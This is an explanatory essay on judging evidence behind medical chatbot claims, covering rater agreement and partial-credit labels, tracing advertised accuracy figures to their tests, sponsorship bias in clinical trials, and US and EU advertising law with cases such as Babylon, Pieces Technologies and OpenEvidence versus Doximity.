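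Cohen's kappa can also be very low when coders agree on almost everything. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored the quality of medical conversations. On one measure, 97.05% of their scores were identical, yet kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation had the top score, so a few disagreements had a large effect on kappa. Authors should publish the raw agreement and the full table of matches next to any chance-corrected figure.

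When raters choose among three labels, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between full and partial as seriously as one between full and none, while a weighted measure treats it as less serious. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, reports both for three people using a scale from 0 to 2. Their agreement on whether answers stuck to their sources was 0.894 on the weighted measure and 0.848 on the unweighted one. The weighted measure suits ordered labels better, but it can hide a persistent dispute over where partial ends and full begins.

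### Partial credit in a safety test

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allowed partial ratings in a test of 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about matters such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot, and a language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations. Another model judged the chatbots' replies on up to 22 safety criteria, 14 of which allowed a partial rating. A partial rating meant that the chatbot handled one part of its response adequately but missed another important part.

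The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a hidden instruction that the user was a teenager and the chatbot should put safety first. With the instruction, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. The rate fell much more on emotional dependence, which covers whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to rely on it.

| Emotional dependence | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
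|---|---|---|
| Fail | 54% | 15% |
| Partial | 42% | 67% |
| Pass (the remainder) | 4% | 18% |

Failures fell by 39 percentage points, but passes rose by only 14. Mock and colleagues point out that many of the replies that no longer failed were still missing something important. If a partial rating counts as half a point, the average score rises by 26.5 points out of 100. A company could make the same improvement sound modest or dramatic by choosing which of these three figures to report.

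Failure rates are also hard to compare when some criteria have a partial level and others don't. A mediocre reply about emotional dependence can be rated partial, but a mediocre reply to indirect signs of suicide risk has to be rated pass or fail. The failure rate on the suicide-risk criterion was 52% both with and without the instruction, but pass-or-fail scoring might have hidden a small improvement in the replies.

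Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the conversations to check the automated judge, with three clinicians per conversation. They found that partial matches made it difficult to tell a complete failure from a partial one. Their agreement was 0.55, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Mock and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies, so the partial label doesn't fully explain it. They also didn't test the label's effect by having the clinicians rate the same conversations again without a partial option.

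Two benchmarks outside medicine come closer to that experiment. Both test AI agents that research a question and write a report, and both compare human verdicts with those of LLM judges. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), dropping the partial level raised agreement by about 20 points. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested three judges on 3,695 verdicts, found that every judge had higher agreement when there were only two labels, and adopted two labels for its scores.

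Some of this gain is automatic, because merging "partial" with "not satisfied" removes every dispute between those two labels without making anyone a better judge. Merging also loses information, since a report that nearly meets a criterion gets the same label as one that ignores it.

A yes-or-no format does not help if the question still contains the word "partial". *Autorubric* (2026) used only yes-or-no criteria to grade students' answers, but one of them asked whether the student had given a partial explanation. On that criterion, the LLM judge and the human grader agreed less often than chance would predict (kappa = −0.385), because the judge tended to give credit where the human did not.

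### Labels that readers can check

The simplest fix is to define each label in writing. The technology trade association ITI does this in *VPAT2.5Rev WCAG February2025* (2025), a template that software vendors use to report how accessible their products are to disabled people. "Partially supports" means that some of a product's functionality doesn't meet a criterion, and "does not support" means that most of it doesn't. These definitions are short and clear, but they overlap, since both are literally true if 60% of the functions fail. A medical table could avoid this by listing the parts each feature requires. For example, an emergency alert might have to cover both chest pain and suicidal thoughts, and would be rated partial if it covered only one.

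An anchor can also name a consequence. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) calls its middle label "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Although this was the most common label, with 33.6% of 1,350 ratings, it is more informative than "partial" because the clinicians had to consider whether the reply could hurt someone.

Another option is to define the middle label narrowly. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) classified language models' responses about mental health treatments. It used "mixed" only when a response recommended a treatment for one purpose and discouraged it for another. It counted conditional advice as a recommendation, so coders couldn't label every hedged answer "mixed".

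Function and evidence also need separate entries. Harvard University's *How to Interpret a VPAT* explains that the accessibility template has one column for the level of support and another for remarks. A table of medical chatbots could go further and separate coverage, reliability and evidence. With invented test results, the three chatbots that shared a half-mark for emergency alerts would then look like this:

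| | Emergencies covered | Alerts sent in test cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | Chest pain | 58 of 60 | Clinic's own test, October 2026 |
| Chatbot Y | Chest pain, suicidal thoughts | 40 of 60 | Clinic's own test, October 2026 |
| Chatbot Z | Chest pain, suicidal thoughts | Unknown | Vendor's demonstration |

"Unknown" should be a separate label, so that readers can tell undocumented features from absent ones. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* has no such label, so a paper that doesn't mention quick adaptation to new tasks gets "none" for that feature. "Unknown" also differs from "not applicable", which would suit a patient emergency alert in a tool that only looks up drug doses for doctors. An "unknown" shouldn't count as zero in a total. If a chatbot has five features marked "full", one marked "none" and two marked "unknown", it has between five and seven of the eight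 features, and the author can print that range.

Finally, two people should label every cell without seeing each other's answers. They can start with a small sample, rewrite any anchor that they read differently, and then code the rest. They should report agreement separately for each column, because high agreement on easy columns can hide low agreement on another. In *SAFE-Teen*, for example, the chosen judge matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of 612 items, but most of those items concerned only whether a criterion applied. On the 58 items where both the clinicians and the judge rated a reply, alpha was 0.66. If two coders still disagree about a cell after discussing it, they can print both labels in the table with a note explaining the dispute.

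## How can a reader tell a documented result from a marketing claim?

In the emergency-alert example, the only evidence for Chatbot Z was its maker's demonstration. Other claims come with a figure, such as "98% accurate", which nobody can judge without knowing which test produced it. A reader therefore has to trace the claim back, past the advertisement and any news stories, to a description of the test. Sometimes no description exists, and then a buyer can't check the claim, though it may still be true.

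### Tracing a claim to its test

A description of a test should specify who ran it and who paid for it. It should also specify which version of the product the testers used, what they compared it with, what the cases were, what they measured, and whether outsiders can see the data and method.

The table below gives the answers for two claims. One is the exam score that Medical Chat gives on the page comparing its chatbot with WebMD's symptom checker. The other comes from *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), in which Tabassum and Kaiser describe a chatbot they built to ask patients about their symptoms and then suggest a condition.

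| | Medical Chat: 98.1% | Tabassum and Kaiser: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Who was behind the test | The company | The system's two designers, at universities in Bangladesh |
| Version | None given on the page; result from January 2024 | GPT-4o with document retrieval |
| Comparator | None for this figure | Five older machine-learning methods |
| Cases | US licensing exam questions, number not given on the page | 84 invented patients with 14 conditions |
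| Measure | Share of questions answered correctly | Share of patients whose condition came first in the system's ranking |
| Data and method | A link to the company's own evaluation | Formulas, settings and results by condition in the paper |

Medical Chat last updated its page in February 2026, when the result was already two years old. It also claims first place on "official leaderboards" but doesn't name them. A first place from January 2024 would mean little now, since recent models get nearly all such questions right.

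Rewriting a claim to include who reported it, when, and what was tested helps a reader judge it. Medical Chat's claim becomes "Medical Chat reported in January 2024 that its chatbot had answered 98.1% of a set of US licensing exam questions correctly." That may well be true, but it doesn't help a patient with a rash choose between Medical Chat and WebMD.

The academic claim is much better documented, and tracing it to its source matters more. In the abstract of the first version, from December 2025, Tabassum and Kaiser call their 90% accuracy "impressive" in a test against traditional methods. In a later version, the best of those methods reach 89%. With 84 patients, that is 76 correct answers against 75. The traditional methods were slightly ahead on the F1 score, which balances missed diagnoses against false ones, at 0.88 to 0.86.

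Tabassum and Kaiser report these figures openly. They argue that a near-tie still favors their system, because it had to interpret free text while the older methods received tidy lists of symptoms. That is reasonable, but the older methods also had disadvantages. Each had learned from a single standard description of each disease, whereas the chatbot could ask questions and asked almost 20 per patient.

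Tabassum and Kaiser report that the right condition was always among the chatbot's top three. They say the older methods can't produce such a list, but at least two of them, Naive Bayes and logistic regression, calculate a probability for every condition, so the researchers could have taken the three highest. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how hard the task was. With only 14 conditions, three random guesses would include the right one 21% of the time.

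A result also depends on the test cases. ChatGPT wrote the patients' stories and the system runs on another OpenAI model, so the stories may describe illnesses in ways that suit the system. All eight of its mistakes were on cases of malaria, hepatitis B and viral fever, and the system ranked viral fever first for only two of the six patients who had it. Tabassum and Kaiser warn that results on invented patients may not carry over to real ones and say the system isn't ready for use.

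They also asked physicians in Dhaka to try the chatbot in June 2026. Seventeen completed a questionnaire rating the chatbot on 18 items, such as the relevance of its questions and the safety of its advice. All 306 ratings were at least 3 out of 5, and the average for each item was between 4.06 and 4.41. When asked about future use in healthcare, six physicians said yes and eleven said "possibly". But they didn't rate any other system, so their ratings can't show that this one is better than ordinary ChatGPT or a nurse with a checklist.

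The rewritten claim is that, in a test with 84 invented patients and 14 possible conditions, a chatbot using GPT-4o picked the right condition for one more patient than much simpler software did.

### Borrowed numbers

A borrowed number is a figure that an author copies from one study and sets beside figures from other studies. Researchers often do this because rerunning every earlier system would be expensive, but the comparison can mislead when the studies used different tests.

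Tabassum and Kaiser summarize five earlier projects in a table with one column for "Accuracy / Performance". The column lists 91.3% for diagnosis from symptoms, 67.6% for exam questions, and 11.8% for MDAgents, a team of cooperating models. The 11.8% is an improvement in accuracy over other methods, but a hurried reader might mistake it for the accuracy itself and think MDAgents is by far the worst system.

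Two of the projects, both now old, have scores on the same three sets of medical questions:

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM | 67.6% | 57.6% | 79.0% |
| Clinical Camel | 60.7% | 54.2% | 77.9% |

Med-PaLM leads on all three test sets, but comparing its MedQA score with Clinical Camel's PubMedQA score would put Clinical Camel ten points ahead. The choice of test affects these scores more than the choice of system. Med-PaLM's scores vary by 21 points across the sets, while the two systems never differ by more than seven points on the same set.

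An accuracy of 60% is more impressive on some tests than on others, partly because some are easier to guess. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so random guessing gets about a third of them right. Guessing gets a fifth right on questions with five options, and about 7% with Tabassum and Kaiser's 14 conditions.

Borrowing another team's figure for a comparison is safer when both figures come from the same questions and scoring method. Even then, one team may have let its model search the web or try each question several times, so an author who borrows a figure should say where it came from and how the original team obtained it.

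### Babylon and the doctors

In June 2018, Babylon Health, a British company with a symptom checker and a video consultation service, announced that its system had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners (GPs). It compared this with the real exam's average pass mark of 72% over five years. However, Babylon had used sample questions and revision material, and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that these might not match the range or standard of the real exam.

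Babylon also published a study in which its system and seven doctors diagnosed written cases, and claimed that the system was about as accurate as the doctors. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied in *The Lancet* later that year. They pointed out that doctors had entered the patients' information, although the product was meant for the public. Babylon's researchers had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant, and one doctor's poor results had skewed the comparison in the system's favor.

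When a study includes only a few doctors, a system can easily beat their average while scoring lower than most of them. Suppose six doctors each get 80% of cases right and the seventh gets 45%. Their average is 75%, so a system that scores 78% "beats the average doctor" even though it scores lower than six of the seven.

Fraser, Coiera and Wong concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in realistic conditions, and that it might do significantly worse. They criticized the evidence but did not test the system themselves. Day, Shah and colleagues later cited their reply in *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (2022) to support the view that some digital health companies had made misleading claims.

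### Published, peer-reviewed and independent

Advertisements often use "published", "peer-reviewed" and "independent" as if they meant the same thing. A result is published if anyone can read it, peer-reviewed if outside experts have examined it for a journal or conference, and independent if the people who ran and paid for the test have no stake in the outcome. A result can have any one of these properties without the other two. Babylon's study, for example, was public, but the company's own researchers wrote it and posted it online without peer review.

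| | Published | Peer-reviewed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company posts its own test result on its website | Yes | No | No |
| A journal has accepted a company's study but not yet released it | No | Yes | No |
| A hospital tests two chatbots and shows the results only to its purchasing staff | No | No | Yes |

The hospital's test might be the most useful of the three for the hospital itself, since it can use the hospital's patients and current versions of the products. But outsiders can't learn from it or notice its mistakes.

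Peer reviewers catch some errors, but they usually read the paper without repeating the test. Peer review also doesn't make a study independent. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*, one of the most selective medical journals. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or a contractor in only one of those trials. A university's name on a paper is therefore weak evidence that the company stayed out of the work.

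Readers often can't find out what a study's sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a cholesterol-lowering statin with another statin or a different kind of drug. Papers on 95 of the trials disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those explained the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor was involved, for example by supplying the drug, analyzing the data or helping to write the paper.

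Testers can have a stake in a result even when no money is involved. Tabassum and Kaiser work at universities, but they designed the chatbot they tested and would naturally like it to succeed. A test by an outside group would be more independent, even if a company paid for it, as long as the company had no say in the results.

### How often is there evidence behind a product?

Two research teams have checked large sets of health technology products for evidence. Neither set consists mainly of chatbots, but both give buyers an idea of what to expect.

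Day and colleagues looked at 224 American digital health companies that had each raised at least $2 million from investors and sold products for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. They gave each company one point for every registered clinical trial and every filing for approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They also read the companies' websites and counted numerical claims about results, such as a percentage reduction in symptoms.

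The median company scored one point, 98 companies (44%) scored none, and 45 (20%) scored five or more. The score had almost no relationship with the number of clinical claims on a company's website, accounting for only about 2% of the variation. Thirty-two companies made at least one numerical claim about patients' health but had no trials or filings.

These figures probably leave out a lot of advertising. Day and colleagues counted only numerical claims, and 43% of the companies had none. A phrase like Medical Chat's "designed around cited medical context" would not have counted. *Clinical Validation of Digital Healthcare Solutions* describes a separate study of 120 health apps that used a broader definition of a claim. None of the apps had FDA approval to make explicit medical claims, but almost half made statements that users could take as medical claims.

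The score is also a rough measure of evidence. A trial adds a point whether or not it shows that the product works, and Day and colleagues didn't check whether any particular trial supported any particular claim. *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness* (Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues, 2023), written by staff at Included Health, a company that offers virtual care and helps patients navigate the health system, argues that the score is unfair to companies whose services don't need FDA approval, and that it should at least take account of factors such as accreditation. Such companies have no reason to file with the FDA, but they can still run trials, and accreditation doesn't show that a specific claim about patients is true.

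The other audit covers software that analyzes medical scans. All the products had a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the audit with products on the market in March 2023. They searched for papers that named each product or its maker, and sorted the papers by what each one measured.

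| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Newly included papers that were independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

Among the 85 products in both audits, the share with a peer-reviewed paper rose from 39% to 81% in three years, so some products may have lacked papers in 2020 because they were new. The small fall in independent papers could be due to chance.

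One paper was enough for a product to count, however, and most papers measured only how accurately the software read scans, not whether radiologists make better decisions with it. Antonissen and colleagues also point out that companies must submit clinical evidence to get a CE mark, but the public can't see it. For a third of the products, then, a hospital could know that assessors had accepted some evidence but would have no peer-reviewed study to read.

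### What happens when the maker pays for the test?

A buyer who ignored every paper that involved the vendor would discard more than half of the newer radiology papers. Drug researchers have faced this problem for decades and have measured how much sponsorship affects results.

In 2006, Heres, Davis and colleagues examined the abstracts of 30 manufacturer-funded trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly with one another, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favored. The physicians agreed every time, and they found that 27 of the 30 abstracts favored the sponsor's drug. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also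 favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same pairs of drugs by different companies therefore reached contradictory conclusions.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible explanations, one of which was the choice of doses. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that more than 8 milligrams of risperidone a day caused extra side effects without working any better, but some later trials by competitors allowed up to 12. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose. The researchers also found reports that described the sponsor's good results in detail but mentioned the bad ones only in a brief sentence at the end.

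A vendor could make a chatbot test unfair, much as a wrong dose can make a drug trial unfair, by running a rival on its free version, switching off its search function or limiting the length of its answers. Each choice could look harmless in a methods section, so the seven questions cover both the version and the comparator.

Later research points to a different main cause. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. For instance, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than in trials of the same combination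 without that sponsor.

Oostrom found that dose, trial length and type of patient explained little of the gap. Most of it disappeared when she added unpublished trials, because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap was also smaller among trials registered in advance, since a publicly registered trial is harder to hide.

Repeating a test costs a chatbot vendor far less than it costs a drug company. If two chatbots are equally good, each new test is roughly a coin toss, and a vendor that runs five has about a 97% chance of winning at least one. It could publish only that win without changing any numbers, so it helps to ask how many other tests the vendor ran, although only the vendor may know.

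*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. These percentages probably exaggerate how common favorable results are in medicine as a whole, because doctors may cite a successful treatment more often than a failed one.

### Why a sponsored result can still be right

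The broadest review is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which combines 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 other studies were favorable, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. The difference is real, but many independent studies also report that the product worked.

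Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader of a vendor's study should therefore compare its summary with its tables.

Heres and colleagues similarly defended the trials they criticized, pointing out that drug companies can afford large trials, regular audits and careful data management. The nine trials in their collection without industry money had between nine and 113 patients per group, and very small groups can easily miss a real difference. The researchers also stressed that most of the problems were subtle and that they couldn't prove any had changed a result.

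Sponsors may also win because they have a good product. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to run trials on their more effective drugs, though they also tend to choose weaker competitors. The bias also doesn't always run in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which covers animal experiments, found that researchers without industry funding reported larger benefits from the drugs. Industry-sponsored researchers still drew favorable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28.

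The schizophrenia drugs are an example. If olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine and quetiapine beats olanzapine, at least one of the three claims must be false, but the other two can be true. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. On symptoms, olanzapine did better than the other two drugs, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. Two of the three claims held up, including the one that suited olanzapine's maker, so anyone who had rejected all three because of their funding would have been wrong about those two.

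It took many trials with different sponsors to find that out, and few chatbots have been on the market long enough for anything similar. Heres and colleagues suggested that drug companies ask their competitors which dose to use. Similarly, a chatbot vendor that wants readers to trust a single sponsored test could ask its rival which version and settings of the rival's chatbot to test, and publish the answer with the results.

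## When may a company say that its medical chatbot is better?

In the United States, a company may advertise its medical chatbot as better than a rival's if it has sound evidence before the advertisement appears. It usually doesn't have to publish that evidence, so a claim can be lawful even if readers can't trace it to a test. European Union law also requires that others be able to verify comparisons with a competitor.

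### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that make objective claims without a "reasonable basis". *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising* (2011), an outline of the rule by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that since 1974 the agency has treated the lack of a reasonable basis as deceptive in itself. The FTC therefore has to prove only that the company lacked adequate evidence for a claim, not that the claim is false.

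The FTC's policy statement on the subject requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. A company that calls its chatbot "more accurate" in March and first tests it in June has broken the rule, even if the test shows that the claim was true. The agency may consider the later test when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For medical chatbots, the potential harm and the cost of testing both favor a demanding standard. A false claim that a chatbot recognizes heart attacks could lead to deaths, and testing a chatbot on several hundred written cases is much cheaper than running a drug trial.

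Most health and safety claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a copy of FTC advice to small businesses. This means tests or studies that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. Under the FTC's 2022 guidance on health products, which also covers health apps, claims of a health benefit generally need randomized controlled trials in people. A company would normally need such a trial to claim that its chatbot "helps patients lower their blood pressure". A well-run test on 500 questions could support the narrower claim that the chatbot "answered more of these 500 questions correctly than Chatbot B".

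The test also has to fit the claim. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, another law firm's summary, advises companies to tailor tests to the specific claim and to look for results that are statistically significant at the 95% level. Doctorina's 3.3-point lead over Kimi K3 doesn't meet that standard, because its confidence interval includes zero. OpenEvidence's perfect score on MedQA came from Darwin, a model that ordinary clinicians can't use, so it would only weakly support a claim about the default model they get.

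A company can sometimes avoid this problem by advertising an ingredient. The telehealth company Zealthy sold compounded versions of semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and told customers that medications with this ingredient had shown average weight loss of 15–20%. Wegovy's maker, Novo, sued, but the court found that it had failed to state a valid claim, according to *Novo struggles once again to allege deception by sellers of compounded drugs* (2026). A chatbot company could similarly advertise that its product "runs on a model that scored 99% on a medical exam", which might be true but would describe the model rather than the product.

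### "Ours is better" and "tests prove ours is better"

A company that says "tests prove our chatbot is more accurate than Chatbot B" is making a claim about its evidence as well as about the two products. The FTC expects a company that says "tests prove", "doctors recommend" or "studies show" to have at least the kind of support it advertises. In FindLaw's example, a company that says two out of three doctors recommend its painkiller needs a reliable survey of doctors. Even a good laboratory test showing that the painkiller works wouldn't be enough.

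On July 20, 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) issued a press release headlined "Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined", and attributed the finding to an independent Stanford-Harvard study. The company therefore needs a study with that result, not just a general reason to think that doctors like its product. Doctors may choose a tool because it is free or fast, so a reader who concludes that OpenEvidence gives better answers is inferring something the headline doesn't state. The FTC holds advertisers responsible for what their words reasonably imply as well as what they state, but not for far-fetched interpretations.

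The difference between the two kinds of claim matters more when a competitor sues. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law, lets a company sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising, whether they are about the advertiser's own product or someone else's. If a rival says only "ours is better", the company suing generally has to prove that this is false, and pointing out that the rival has no evidence isn't enough. If the rival says "tests prove ours is better", the company can win by showing that the tests don't support the claim, even if nobody knows which product is better.

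A statement can also be literally true but misleading. A company that sues over such a statement usually needs evidence of how the audience understood it, such as a survey. The misled group can be well short of a majority, according to *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can’t use surveys the way competitors can*, a legal blog post. This part of the Lanham Act protects commercial interests, so patients can't sue under it and have to rely on state consumer law or regulators.

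### How bad does a study have to be?

A claim that rests on a real study can be hard to defeat in court. For example, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) announced that patients taking its prostate cancer drug had a 51% lower risk of death than patients taking Bayer's. The figure came from an observational study, in which researchers examined the records of patients whose doctors had already chosen a drug. Bayer asked a federal court in New York to stop the advertising, and the court refused in April 2026. *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* (2026) describes the arguments.

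Bayer mainly objected that its drug had gone to sicker patients. Most of them had received it for a use regulators had not yet approved, and Bayer argued that doctors would have prescribed it this way mainly to frail patients who couldn't tolerate the alternatives. But its experts had no data showing that these patients were frailer. J&J's expert calculated that a hidden difference could explain the result only if it made patients 350% more likely both to receive Bayer's drug and to die. Bayer had also used the same data sources and the same kind of risk figure in its own research.

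Bayer then objected to the wording. About 92% of patients on J&J's drug survived, compared with about 86% on Bayer's, so the "51%" describes a gap of roughly six percentage points. The court thought doctors would recognize that the figure was relative. It was less comfortable with the claim that the drug "reduces" deaths, because observational studies usually can't establish cause, but J&J's press release had described the study as "real-world" at least 14 times.

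The audience mattered to this decision. Bayer argued that the press release also reached the public through search engines and AI-generated answers, and offered evidence that patients can influence what doctors prescribe. J&J's evidence suggested that its announcements targeted only doctors, and the court judged the wording by what doctors would understand. A company that advertises a patient-facing chatbot as making "half as many dangerous mistakes", without saying that the rates are 1% and 2%, can't count on the same defense.

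Under the ruling, a company can still win a challenge if the study's defects are so severe that it can't support the claim, for example because it compared unlike things. A challenge might succeed if the study tested one chatbot's paid version against another's free version without disclosing this, but probably not if the disagreement is about whether five graders were enough.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

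The best-known government case about accuracy claims for medical AI came from Texas. It involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. The software isn't a chatbot for patients, but the company advertised it with the same kind of figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate under 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The two limits are equal but apply to different categories of error.

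In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending patient data to the company in real time. He went further in his press release, saying the investigation found that the company had made deceptive claims.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its error rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only the reporting of hallucination rates and didn't mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard way of classifying such errors by severity.

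The settlement includes no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. For five years, Pieces must explain what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the result. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must also tell customers what data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and which limitations or misuses could harm patients. The state can end the agreement after one year if the company asks.

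The requirement to define the metric is useful because a hospital can't tell from "<1 per 100,000" alone whether the rate is per summary or per sentence. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 summaries would contain one. If the rate applied to sentences and each summary had 20, there would be about 1,080 severe errors.

Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. Even if reviewers found no severe errors in a random sample, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. They would also have to notice every severe error. No court decided whether Pieces had evidence of this kind, so the case doesn't establish that its figures were false.

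### OpenEvidence against Doximity

The most prominent recent lawsuit between makers of medical chatbots began when OpenEvidence accused Doximity of accessing its platform without authorization. The case came to include allegations of corporate espionage and of people posing as doctors. Doximity denied this and countersued, accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims (Van Alstin, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*). A quarterly financial report from Doximity gives most of the dates.

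| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenEvidence sues Doximity in federal court in Massachusetts |
| September 2025 | Doximity files counterclaims for false advertising under the Lanham Act, breach of state consumer law, and defamation |
| January 2026 | The court lets all of Doximity's counterclaims proceed, but dismisses the false-advertising and consumer-law counterclaims of its subsidiary, Pathway Medical |
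| May 2026 | The court lets Doximity add claims about further statements by OpenEvidence |
| June 2026 | The court pauses the case for mediation at both companies' request |
| October 2026 | News of a settlement |

The case ended in a settlement (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), without a verdict on whether OpenEvidence's advertising was false. The January ruling didn't resolve that question either, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

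OpenEvidence had filed two similar suits against other competitors. It dropped the one against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled the other, against Veracity Health, about a week later.

The companies also disagreed about test results while the lawsuit was on hold. After Doximity's assistant came first on the NOHARM benchmark in July 2026, OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed its score. He told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that the study wasn't peer-reviewed and that a rigorous study wouldn't let AI systems with "perfect memories" ask for re-tests. If Doximity advertised its first place, the re-test objection would be more useful in court, because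 a system that had already seen the cases would have had an unfair advantage, while a study without peer review can still be sound.

Investors, as well as competitors and regulators, can object to exaggerated claims. Law360's *Health Data Co. Inks $4.8M Settlement To End Investor Suit* reports that the health diagnostics company formerly known as Sema4 agreed to pay $4.8 million to investors who said it had misled them about an AI data platform that didn't exist.

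### The European Union's conditions

Directive 2006/114/EC governs comparative advertising in the European Union. It covers any advertisement that identifies a competitor or its products, even by implication, so it would cover a vendor's capability table with rivals' names in the rows. Article 4 permits such a comparison only if it meets every one of a list of conditions. These are the most relevant to chatbots:

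| Condition | A comparison that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| The products meet the same needs or have the same purpose | A symptom checker for patients against a drug reference for doctors |
| The comparison is objective and covers material, relevant, verifiable and representative features | "Understands you better", with no measure of understanding |
| It isn't misleading | A current paid version against a rival's old free version, with no note saying so |
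| It doesn't discredit or denigrate the competitor | "Only a fool would trust Chatbot B" |

A comparison is "verifiable" only if the advertisement's audience can check it, so a test report that the company keeps to itself is not enough. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser that leaves out the details of a comparison must tell the audience where and how to examine them. People without the necessary expertise must be able to have someone else check the details. A chatbot company that followed this rule would link its "more accurate" claim to the test cases, the versions tested and the scores.

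Under Article 7 of the directive, courts or authorities can require an advertiser to supply evidence for its factual claims. If the advertisement makes a comparison, they can require the evidence within a short time. They can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence doesn't arrive or isn't good enough.

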